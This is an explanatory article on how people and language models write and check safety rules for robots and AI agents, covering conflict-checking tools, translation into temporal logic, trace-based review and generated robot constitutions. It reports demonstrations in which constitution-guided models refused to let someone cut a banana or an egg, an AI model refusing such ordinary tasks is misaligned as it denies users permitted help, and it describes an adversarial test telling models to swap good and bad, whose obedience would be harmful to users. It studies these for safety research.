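| Redundancy | Removing the rule would not permit anything new | A trace that obeys all the other rules and breaks this one | None exists |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the robot is meant to do | A trace that obeys every rule and includes the wanted behavior | None exists |
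| Insufficiency | The rules permit something harmful | A trace that obeys every rule and includes the harm | It finds one |

As an example of redundancy, suppose the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Two other rules require it to give a signal as soon as it receives the request and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. If the robot obeys these two rules, it also obeys the 30-minute rule, which is therefore redundant. But if somebody later changes the 20 minutes to 40, the two rules will no longer guarantee the 30-minute limit, which is a reason to think before deleting it.

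Rules can be too restrictive when their time limits add up to less time than people want. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, so it has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If people also want it to be able to stay for half an hour, no trace that follows the rules will allow it, and the tool highlights the parts of the rules responsible.

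*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous case involving a home-care robot called ALMI. When the robot finds someone on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. To respect autonomy, an exception forbids the call for four minutes if the person does not agree to it. But an unconscious person cannot agree, so the exception also forbids the call when it is most needed. The repaired exception applies only if the person is responsive, so the robot also needs a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

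The software depends on people to state what they want and what they fear. It can't search for a trace in which an undressed user is exposed until somebody has named that harm. It also matches events by name, so if a lawyer writes SupportCalled and an engineer writes CallSupport, it will treat them as unrelated and may miss a conflict between their rules. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that these professions bring different and potentially conflicting jargon, and describes using language models to identify related terms.

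Passing the conflict check does not guarantee that the rules are free of conflicts either. The check looks for responses that other rules already block when the trigger occurs, and Feng and colleagues leave out more indirect conflicts, where the response is not already blocked at that point.

### Nine systems and 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including care robots, a forest drone that treats tree diseases and a self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They worked in teams of two to five, each with at least one technical and one non-technical member. Each team reviewed its rules by hand and agreed on them before anyone ran the tool, so people from different professions had discussed the rules and still missed the faults described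 below.

| Fault | Genuine cases |
|---|---|
| Conflict in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Over-restriction | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |

These categories add up to 68 faults, but the paper's abstract gives 62, its table of repairs gives 63, and a later paper on the same 233 rules gives 40. The difference between 68 and 63 comes from only two of the systems, but the paper does not explain it, so the categories are more useful than any of the totals.

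The tool found no rule that conflicted with the others every time it applied, probably because the manual review had removed any such rule. Each remaining conflict depended on two or three measures out of 20 to 33. People seem to notice rules that always clash but often miss those that clash only in an unusual combination of circumstances, which is where a computer search helps most.

More than half of the 68 faults were omissions, or "insufficiencies", where someone could name a harm that the team's rules did not prevent. The teams dismissed six further warnings as spurious, sometimes after a long discussion, for example about whether it was harmful to let patients disconnect their own health sensors.

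Of the 87 changes made to repair the rules, 60% added a rule and 23% refined an existing one. The self-driving car accounted for 20 of the 52 added rules, but even without it, additions made up about half of the changes. The teams also defined 15 new events or measures, so some of the gaps were in what the machine had to be able to detect or do.

Mixed teams can evidently leave gaps in their rules, as the two hospital teams did in their lists of hazards. Larger teams may leave fewer. Grouping the published figures by team size gives this pattern:

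| People in the team | Systems | Rules | Insufficiencies | Per 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 45 | 13 | 29 |
| 3 | 2 | 48 | 10 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 109 | 14 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 1 | 3 |

However, both two-person teams worked on systems still being designed. The three systems at that stage had 30 insufficiencies per 100 rules, compared with 12 for the others, so system maturity could explain the pattern just as well as team size. A team would also score well if nobody had thought of many harms to check.

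The study has other limits. The eight rule writers were also co-authors, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the tool. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many of the faults another afternoon of discussion would have uncovered. The rule writers thought that going straight to the tool would have saved them at least 10 hours, but the manual review may have caught problems that the tool cannot. Most importantly for comparing rule writers, the paper does not separate errors by profession, so it cannot show whether the lawyer left out different things from the engineers.

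### Explaining the results to people without technical training

The early version of LEGOS-SLEEC was hard to use. Users who mistyped a name or forgot to define an event had to guess what was wrong, and a report on a single conflict listed the value of every measure at every moment. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version that points out these errors, completes words as the user types and shows only the measures relevant to the fault.

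Four people tried both versions. The table shows how long each of them took to understand and resolve a fault, apparently in minutes.

| Participant | Conflict, old version | Conflict, new version | Insufficiency, old version | Insufficiency, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Software engineer | 3.5 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Psychologist | 6.3 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
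| Doctor | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Everyone was faster with the new version, although each person worked on different systems with the two versions. The software engineer had no clear advantage. The philosopher, who had the same tasks as the engineer, was slightly faster on three of the four, and the doctor had the shortest time in every column. With one person from each profession, these differences could easily be chance. Kolyakov and colleagues measured speed, not the quality of the repaired rules.

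Insufficiencies remained harder to fix than conflicts. The new version lists existing rules that mention the same events as the harm, so the author can decide whether to change one or write another. The list helped when it contained three rules, but much less when it contained nine.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain the output of a different checker. That checker reports a conflict as a bare sequence of events, measures and clock ticks. The language model takes this sequence, the rules and a description of the system, then describes a situation in which the rules conflict and suggests two ways to fix them.

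Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair four deliberate faults. With the language model, both groups repaired all four, and one group did so in half the time. Without it, on a different system, both ran out of time after repairing two. Participants found the model's explanations helpful, but some of the rules it suggested contained syntax errors.

In this test, a group succeeded when the checker stopped reporting faults. That is a weak measure of safety, because deleting either of two conflicting rules removes the conflict. If one rule requires the robot to call an ambulance and another forbids it, the group can clear the fault by deleting either one.

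*SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) describes a tool that brings SLEEC rules into FRET, NASA's requirements tool. This may make it easier for engineers outside the original research groups to try the rules.

### Who decides when two professions disagree

Software can prove that two rules conflict, but a person has to choose which one takes priority. Even a repair that looks technical can settle a moral question. One rule requires the ALMI robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose someone falls, refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by minute 3, but it may not call until minute 4 because the person refused help.

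Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling from four minutes to one. The robot can then call between minutes one and three, which removes the conflict. But the shorter ban also applies when there is no fire, so a person who falls and clearly refuses help can rely on that refusal for only one minute. An ethicist might prefer to lift the ban only if the alarm sounds. That is harder to write in SLEEC, because the robot checks for exceptions at the moment of the fall, and the alarm may come later. Calinescu and colleagues also describe run-time safeguards that give a smoke alarm priority over a refusal, so shortening the ban may not have been necessary.

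Who takes part also affects how conflicts between rules are resolved. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) studies a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The paper's tool found a conflict when a patient switched from full to partial monitoring while the system was tracking their vital signs outdoors. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve it. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The group agreed to anonymize the data and change how the system transmits it, and removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

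This may have been a reasonable compromise, but the people who agreed to it included no patient, doctor or lawyer. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard" ethical constraints such as safety, which nobody may trade away, from "soft" values such as privacy and autonomy, which people may balance against other goals. Yet they list data-protection regulations among the sources of the consent requirement. A lawyer might have argued that at least part of that requirement was not negotiable.

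Townsend and colleagues' 2025 paper assigns moral choices to people and has the robot carry them out. It recommends that those people imagine not knowing which position they will occupy, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. A nurse deciding whether a robot may override a refusal would have to consider that she might be the patient. Townsend and colleagues had not yet collected any stakeholders' views, so the paper describes a procedure but gives no evidence of how well different professions would follow it.

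Some disagreements are about thresholds. The curtain rule depends on whether a user is "highly distressed", and a psychologist and a lawyer could set that threshold very differently. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose using fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true, so that the robot's behavior doesn't change abruptly at a single threshold. Somebody still has to decide how much distress outweighs how much privacy.

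A reasonable division of authority would let lawyers rule out what the law forbids and engineers rule out what the machine cannot do. Calinescu and colleagues report that non-technical authors often propose technically infeasible rules, while engineers overlook subtleties in the rules. Within those limits, the people who will live with the robot, or someone who represents them, have a stronger claim to decide than the experts.

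Townsend and colleagues warned in 2022 that discussion can reveal deeper disagreements than anyone expected, and that people may have to live with some of them. According to Calinescu and colleagues, the field has not yet solved how to settle such conflicts or how to know when a set of rules is sufficient. They would cancel the robot if the group cannot agree and regard that as a good result, but a company that has already built most of it may be reluctant to do so.

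## Having a language model draft the constraints

People from different professions need many hours to agree on rules, so a company may be tempted to ask a language model to write them. The easiest job to test is translating a written sentence into logic, because researchers can compare the model's formula with an expert's. A model can also propose rules that nobody has stated, or revise a rule after somebody finds a case where it fails. These jobs are harder to judge because there is no agreed list of right answers.

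### Translating a sentence into logic

Earlier systems split translation into small steps. nl2spec had a model translate fragments of a sentence separately, so a user could correct one fragment without rewriting the whole formula. Lang2LTL first replaced domain-specific phrases with placeholder symbols. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) says users still had to check the results by reading formulas, which can be as hard as writing them.

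Newer general-purpose models often succeed without this help. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from seven real software specifications. Each model translated each requirement five times, in separate sessions. Newcomb and Ochoa judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted any with the right meaning, even if it differed from their own.

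| Model | Correct on a single try | Requirements with at least one correct formula in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

With only 15 requirements, 93% means there was one requirement the model never got right, and 87% means there were two. GPT 5.2's 17% error rate is lower than the 28% for the researchers who wrote LTL in Greenman and colleagues' first study, but the sentences were different, so the figures do not show who is better.

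Newcomb and Ochoa's difficulty ratings did not always match how well the models did. All six models were right every time on one requirement rated "hard", but only five of 30 formulas were right for one rated "medium". That requirement allowed an operator to override a system manually except under two special conditions. The models typically wrote that the operator may override whenever neither condition holds, which does not rule out permission when either one does.

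Under another requirement, only the person who started a call may talk, and everyone else may only listen. Only eight of the models' 30 formulas were right. The wrong ones often covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. The most common fault overall, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In another 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system broke the rule.

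Checking formulas by hand is slow, and a reviewer can make the same mistakes as the model. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the program NuSMV to check whether a model's formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. Two formulas are equivalent if no trace satisfies one and violates the other.

This check works only if both formulas use the same basic facts. If the expert's formula uses "the cell is empty" and the model's uses "the scanner reads empty", a program cannot compare them. Researchers therefore usually give the model a list of facts to use. That makes the test easier than the real job, because somebody at the packing cell must choose between those two facts, and the wrong choice could hide a false assumption about the scanner.

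Danso and colleagues found that models handled the grammar of LTL better than its meaning. The models did substantially better when they built each formula as Python code. In a further test on 56 security requirements, where the models worked without a list of facts, the main error was a temporal operator that covered the wrong part of the formula. People make this error too, for example when they write G(e → m) for an emergency stop that should hold the arm still from then on.

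Mendoza and colleagues used requirements closer to physical safety. Their 218 requirements included 121 for a medical ventilator, 46 for robots in the nuclear industry and 15 for Lockheed Martin aviation systems. They counted a model's formula as correct if it was equivalent to one that experts considered plausible. In the best method, the model wrote in a controlled language such as FRETISH, and software translated the result into logic. When every method had ten attempts at each requirement, this one produced a plausible formula for about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many requirements as the best alternative.

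Even so, 1,000 attempts produced no plausible formula for 31 of the 218 requirements (14%). Mendoza and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models would probably fail less often. But part of the difficulty is that some requirements are ambiguous. Experts found as many as 64 plausible meanings for a single ventilator requirement, and a model can't identify which one its author meant from the sentence alone.

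One of the aviation requirements covers what an autopilot must do on "exceeding sensor limits". The requirement could apply once, when the reading first crosses the limit, or at every moment while the reading stays above it. Somebody who knows the aircraft has to decide which. Home users face the same choice between an event and a state.

### Choosing a formula by judging traces

If a model offers several formulas, somebody has to choose one, which Newcomb and Ochoa note would probably take some familiarity with temporal logic. They had each model explain its formula in ordinary language. This can help, but a model that has misunderstood the logic may also explain the formula incorrectly.

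A person can judge examples instead of reading formulas. *Eventually, Understanding*, a March 2026 talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, illustrated this with the sentence "The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first." One candidate formula, r ∧ F(G ¬r), requires the light to be on at the first moment and eventually to go off for good, so it allows the light to stay on for three moments, which the correct formula, ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r), rules out. Someone who can't read either formula can still see that three moments of red doesn't fit the sentence.

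Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, describe a tool called PICK that works this way:

1. The user describes the rule in ordinary language, and a language model produces several candidate formulas.
2. Software looks for traces on which the candidates disagree and shows them two at a time.
3. The user accepts or rejects each trace, or marks it "unsure".
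4. An accepted trace counts for every candidate that allows it and against every candidate that forbids it. A rejected trace counts against every candidate that allows it.
5. The tool removes a candidate that has two answers against it. The last one left must also have at least one answer in its favor.

Suppose a model gives the supervisor the three packing-cell formulas from earlier. As before, p means a person is in the cell, s means the arm is slow, and the last moment repeats forever.

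| Trace | What happens | s U ¬p | G(p → (s U ¬p)) | G(p → s) | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| { } {p} {p, s} { } | The arm is still fast when somebody enters | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Rejects |
| { } {p, s} {p, s} {p, s} | Somebody enters and stays, and the arm is slow | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Accepts |
| {p, s} {p, s} {p, s} | Somebody is inside from the start and stays, and the arm is slow | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Accepts |

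Each of the first two formulas conflicts with two of these answers, so only the correct one, G(p → s), is left, and the supervisor never has to read it.

She could still wrongly reject the second and third traces because a technician should not stay in the cell forever. The tool would then remove the right formula and keep the unworkable G(p → (s U ¬p)), which it would select as soon as she accepted a trace of an ordinary visit. To avoid this, she has to judge only whether the arm behaved acceptably.

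Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with 50 people recruited online who had programming experience and knew some basic logic. The researchers did not assume that the participants knew LTL. The candidate formulas came from Greenman and colleagues' two studies, not from a model. People trained in LTL had written them for the same three sentences, and some were wrong.

| Participants | Task | Correct answers |
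|---|---|---|
| Online participants using PICK | Judge traces | 84 of 150 (56%) |
| Trained participants, first study | Write a formula | 104 of 240 (43%) |
| Trained participants, second study | Write a formula | 59 of 134 (44%) |

PICK had a clear advantage only on the sentence about a red light that comes on exactly once. The other two sentences showed no statistically significant difference. The sentence about the light is easy to get wrong in the same way as the one about the warning horn that must sound exactly once, and a trace in which the light comes on twice makes the mistake easy to notice.

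These figures do not show that untrained people are better at LTL, because choosing from a list that contains the right answer is easier than writing a formula, and the three groups took part in separate studies. PICK users still got 44% of their answers wrong, which would be far too many for a safety constraint that nobody else checks. The workload was reasonable, with a median of eight judgments for three candidates and 13 for nine.

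Prasad and colleagues made a fairer comparison for text patterns and for rules about who may open or edit a file. Some participants chose from a list of candidates, and others judged examples. In one text-pattern task, no candidate was correct. Only 26% of those who chose from the list realized this, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. This is encouraging for safety because the right formula may well be missing from a model's suggestions, as it was for 14% of Mendoza and colleagues' requirements.

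In the file-access tasks, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely to eliminate every candidate rule as those who chose from the list. They sometimes rejected the right rule this way, but the user then knows that a rule is missing, which is less dangerous than trusting a wrong one.

Mendoza and colleagues' tool can handle hundreds of candidates by picking traces that eliminate about half of those remaining, whichever answer the user gives. It never needed more than 11 traces for a requirement, compared with 93 for an earlier method. However, the "user" in this test was a program that always answered according to an expert's formula. A person who judges each trace correctly 95% of the time would get all 11 right only about 57% of the time, and a single mistake can eliminate the right formula. PICK tolerates more mistakes because it removes a candidate only after two answers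 against it. In early trials, when one answer was enough, many people eliminated every candidate.

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues are more skeptical of examples, at least for choosing between computer programs. They argue that people often label examples wrongly and that the labels may not capture what the user wants. In their system, the user instead picks from a few descriptions of general behavior. The supervisor might find "the arm is slow whenever anybody is inside" easier to judge than a trace that never ends, but she would have to interpret English again.

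Both approaches depend on the facts used in the formulas. As with menus, a label such as "person inside" can hide the scanner's blind spot, so the supervisor could judge every trace correctly and still approve an unsafe rule.

### Robot constitutions

A translation tool needs a sentence to start from. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had models propose the rules as well. They use "constitution" to mean a list of rules in ordinary language that an AI model receives with every request.

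The process began with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model suggested a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules to prevent the bad outcomes. For a scene with a chainsaw on a table, for example, it wrote a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Software went through thousands of such rules and added a new one to the constitution only if the existing rules did not already cover it and it raised no ethical conflict.

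The researchers also had a model revise the rules by repeatedly generating a situation in which following a rule would go wrong, then writing an amendment to deal with it. For example, Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery. An amendment about minimizing harm would allow the operation. The process could reveal only the failures that the model generated.

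Sermanet and colleagues tested a constitution by asking a model whether particular instructions violated it. They compared its answers with 1,140 labels, which came from people's votes on whether the instructions were undesirable. In a second, adversarial test, the researchers told the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly. The table shows how often the model agreed with people.

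| Constitution | Ordinary test | Adversarial test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The Three Laws after ten rounds | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Nine rules by Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Anthropic's nine after ten rounds | 87.9% | 74.0% | 80.9% |
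| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The rise from 68.7% to 80.6% is an average over the two tests, and much of it comes from the adversarial one. In the ordinary test, the 32 generated rules did worse than no constitution, and after five rounds of amendment they did only about three percentage points better than no constitution. The researchers had to ask a slightly different question when there was no constitution, which they say put that condition at a disadvantage.

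The human-written rules did surprisingly well. In the ordinary test, the three rules Asimov wrote for a short story came within two points of the amended set of 32, and Anthropic's nine came even closer. Generated rules had a clearer advantage in the adversarial test, probably because a detailed rule leaves less room for a model with bad values to interpret it. For example, such a model could more easily twist "do what a good person would do" than "do not leave the fenced area."

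Amending Anthropic's rules improved them, but amending Asimov's made them worse, so more revision is not always better. The top score is also probably partly due to luck, because it is the highest among 339 constitutions tested on one set of questions.

The best constitution would also be hard to check. Sermanet and colleagues write that "humans should carefully review a constitution before using it", but this one runs to about 298,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, and a reviewer could easily miss a bad amendment. Most organizations would be wise to prefer another generated constitution, which scored 82.3% on average with only 12,545 characters.

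Some of the generated rules were too strict. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let somebody cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. In another, it objected to cutting an egg because a rule protected living things. Almost anyone would find the first refusal too strict, but judgments about the second depend on moral views that differ between people. The researchers conclude that people should amend a constitution to fit the values of the group that will use it.

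The human votes are a reasonable test of common sense. Most people can tell that a robot should not crush trash while a curious child stands beside it. But they would not know how hard a particular gripper can squeeze a finger before the finger breaks, so a constitution's agreement with their votes is weak evidence that it contains the right force limits.

Google DeepMind's later version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to that problem. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports a gap between models' performance on text and on other kinds of input. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper about governing autonomous robots, the benchmark includes limits for particular robot bodies, such as how much force they may use. Every major model violated the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. These models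 included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. A further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with the Gemini Robotics 2 model in July 2026.

A model that fails to account for a stated limit may also omit a necessary one when it drafts a constitution.

### Specifications written by AI agents

A language model can also write a specification for other AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which one agent managed the project and eight others wrote code. In one task, the team built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of at most $1,000 per patient.

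The two goals conflicted by design, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams generally caught fewer cases than a single agent. In some runs, the manager had to write a safety specification before dividing up the work, and in others it had to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety. The table shows the estimated improvement over an ordinary team, based on runs with five Claude models.

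| Arrangement | Additional share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Safety specification | 15 percentage points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The specification helped only modestly on its own, and its effect varied between models. It seems to have made the agents more cautious about their own parts of the program, but they did not test the whole system or discover harm more often. A safety lead, an agent with clear responsibility for safety, did both more often. Combining a specification with a safety lead was also the most reliable arrangement in a second task, recommending news articles, although it only partly closed the gap for one model.

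People had already stated the 95% goal, so the manager did not have to discover that missed sepsis was a hazard. The experiment shows that a written specification can keep several agents focused on a known goal when they divide up a job, but not whether an agent would add a safety goal that its users had forgotten.

### Do models remove the need for expertise?

The case for relying on models is strongest for translating requirements into temporal logic. Few packing companies employ a specialist who can do this, and the best models now write correct formulas for most ordinary requirements. If the supervisor can choose among those formulas by judging traces, she may need a specialist only when the tool eliminates every candidate or she cannot tell whether a trace is acceptable. Prasad and colleagues expect tools like theirs to remain useful as models improve, because better candidates will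 still differ on questions the original sentence leaves open.

Models could also help people think of hazards. A model can suggest hundreds of dangerous situations in the time a group takes to discuss a few. It could play much the same role as the newcomer from the accounts office, including raising false alarms. None of the studies here compared a model's list of hazards with one from people who run the machine.

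Someone still has to recognize wrong and missing rules, and each takes a different kind of knowledge. A trace can reveal a wrong rule even to someone without training, but a missing rule may leave nothing to look at. For example, software can show the supervisor a trace in which the night shift has propped the gate open only if someone has put "gate open" on the list of facts. A language model might suggest adding it, since gates are a common hazard. It is much less likely to suggest adding that parcels fall at one corner of the conveyor, unless a packer has mentioned it.

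## Checking that a constraint says what its author meant

Whether a person or a language model drafts a constraint, somebody has to approve it before a machine uses it. Two experiments at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory suggest that reading the formula alone is a poor check, though many researchers assume it is enough because every symbol has an exact meaning.

### Judging whether a rule is good enough

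Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, began by looking for evidence that people can interpret specifications in temporal logic. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this, but none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

They then recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. Participants saw small grid maps from a game of capture the flag, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players. Beside each map was an STL rule limiting where the blue players could be and when. Participants had to decide whether the rule guaranteed a blue win, and chose one of three answers:

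- The rule is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- The rule is invalid, because blue can obey it and still lose.

After some practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 rules drawn at random from a set of 60, and earned money for each correct answer. They averaged 13.6 correct answers, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and approving every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 rules were valid.

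Participants approved valid rules more often than they rejected them, and did the same with rules that allowed blue to lose, by a wide margin in both cases. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a good rule has to exclude every losing plan. A supervisor at the packing cell could make the same mistake by picturing an ordinary visit, seeing that the arm stays slow and approving the rule. Approving a bad rule is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, which usually only wastes time.

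Siu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they reanalyzed data from Greenman and colleagues' first LTL study, in which trained students and researchers judged single traces. Those participants did better overall, but in one of the three groups, correct answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones for traces that violated the formula.

Familiarity with formal methods helped modestly. Its correlation with the score was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's rankings. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and equally so whether right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A manager therefore can't rely on a specialist's confidence to decide which rules need rechecking.

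Each rule appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but no format made them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Thinking through everything a rule permits may have been harder.

### Asking people to construct examples

If people approve rules too quickly, making them work through examples might help. In *STL*, a follow-up with a similar title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. A blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten rules as either valid or invalid.

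One group judged the rules directly. The others first had to draw paths on the map. They needed three winning paths that obeyed a rule to approve it, or one losing path that obeyed it to reject it. For some of them, software blocked any path that broke the rule.

| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rule directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without a software check | 66% | 36 minutes |
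| Drew paths with a software check | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy averaged 65% overall, and the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent without clearly improving their answers.

One reason is that many of the examples were wrong. Without the software check, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. But correct examples could mislead people too. When a rule was faulty, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. This makes sense because a faulty rule may allow many winning paths, and drawing three of them meets the requirement for approving it.

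Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect this time, but only seven participants rated theirs above 3 out of 5, so the result is weak evidence about specialists. Participants were not significantly worse at judging faulty rules than valid ones, so the tendency to approve may depend on the task. Two experiments are too few to show when it appears.

The average scores of 45% in the first study and 65% in the second aren't directly comparable, because the first offered three answers and the second offered two. Guessing alone would score 33% in the first and 50% in the second, so the averages were 12 and 15 points above chance. Somebody who rejected a faulty rule for the wrong reason scored nothing in the first study but would have been right in the second. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up on the task and used different rules, with the operators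 written out as words.

### Would people who know the setting do better?

One objection is that nobody has years of experience with an invented grid game. A packer knows where people stand and what usually goes wrong at work, so they might notice a bad rule that a stranger would miss.

Both teams accept part of this. Siu and colleagues do not apply their percentages directly to real robots. They note that all their participants were new to the task, had no sense of how often such rules are faulty and lost nothing by approving a bad one. Even the formal-methods specialists may have had little practice at checking rules by hand. Hurley and colleagues say that participants familiar with the task would have been more useful, but that using them would require a more defined task. They chose a game because the intentions of a real robot's users are often hard to pin down, and they could not have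 marked the answers without a clear intention.

They also argue that if people struggle to check a rule against something as simple as winning a game, they are likely to do worse on harder cases. I expect domain knowledge to help with part of the problem. Everyone in these studies could recognize a loss, but they often failed to find the losing path among all the paths a rule allowed. A packer's experience could suggest where to look, but the packer could still miss a losing path.

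Knowing the setting can make a constraint harder to check. According to Siu and colleagues, participants in Vinter's experiments with the notation Z reasoned informally when a specification referred to real things, relying on what they knew about those things instead of following the logic. A packer who reads "the arm is slow until the cell is clear" may likewise fill in the sensible behavior from memory instead of working out what the words require.

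### A review procedure

Reading a rule is an unreliable way to check that it says what its author meant, so a review should give people more definite tasks. The steps below combine suggestions from several fields. The evidence for them varies a lot from step to step, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

1. *State the intent separately.* Before looking at the formula, the supervisor writes, "Nobody should be within reach of a fast-moving arm."
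2. *Write traces that should pass and fail.* She describes an ordinary visit, a visit that never ends and one in which the arm speeds up while Ben is still inside.
3. *Search for behavior that obeys the rule but defeats the intent.* A packer leans over the fence, so nobody is "in the cell", and the arm swings past at full speed.
4. *Test whether the rule can pass trivially.* An engineer checks that the simulation includes people entering the cell.
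5. *Ask somebody from another discipline to review it.* A maintenance technician or a lawyer repeats the search without having seen the supervisor's list.

#### Stating the intent

The case for stating the intent separately from the formula rests mostly on logic. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. If the formula is the only written record of what the supervisor wanted, a reviewer has nothing to compare it with.

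*Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) offers some evidence that people can clarify their intentions in stages. Users describe a robot's task in ordinary language and then as a list of steps. The interface removes steps that later ones already imply, and asks whether the user cares about each remaining action or only about its result. For example, a nurse may tell a robot to take medicine to room 1201 when she only wants the patient to have it. If the patient is in the hallway, a robot that follows her words will go past the patient to the empty room and then come back. Li and Porfirio report that the method helped people refine their original requests, but they studied tasks, not safety rules.

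No study here tests whether writing the intent down first leads reviewers to catch more faulty rules. Writing it down is clearly not enough by itself, since participants in both STL experiments knew exactly what the rule was supposed to achieve.

#### Writing example traces

The best evidence from studies of people that examples help with checking comes from programming. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation (2024)*, 15 programmers had to find the correct program, if there was one, among five that a language model had suggested. They succeeded 40% of the time, and 84% of the time when they first marked two example tests as "pass" or "fail". Some of this gain came from the tool removing programs that conflicted with their answers, which left them fewer to read.

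A third version of the tool hid each test's result, and the programmers had to supply it. Their success rate was 64%, not significantly better than 40%. One test concerned the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3.

People who would have written 3 might also have accepted 3 if the tool had shown it to them, as the study acknowledges, so this result may not be a reason to have people judge answers instead of producing them. For a safety constraint, it seems wiser for the supervisor to write down whether each trace should pass before she learns whether the formula accepts it. She can then see any disagreement and work out whether she or the formula is wrong.

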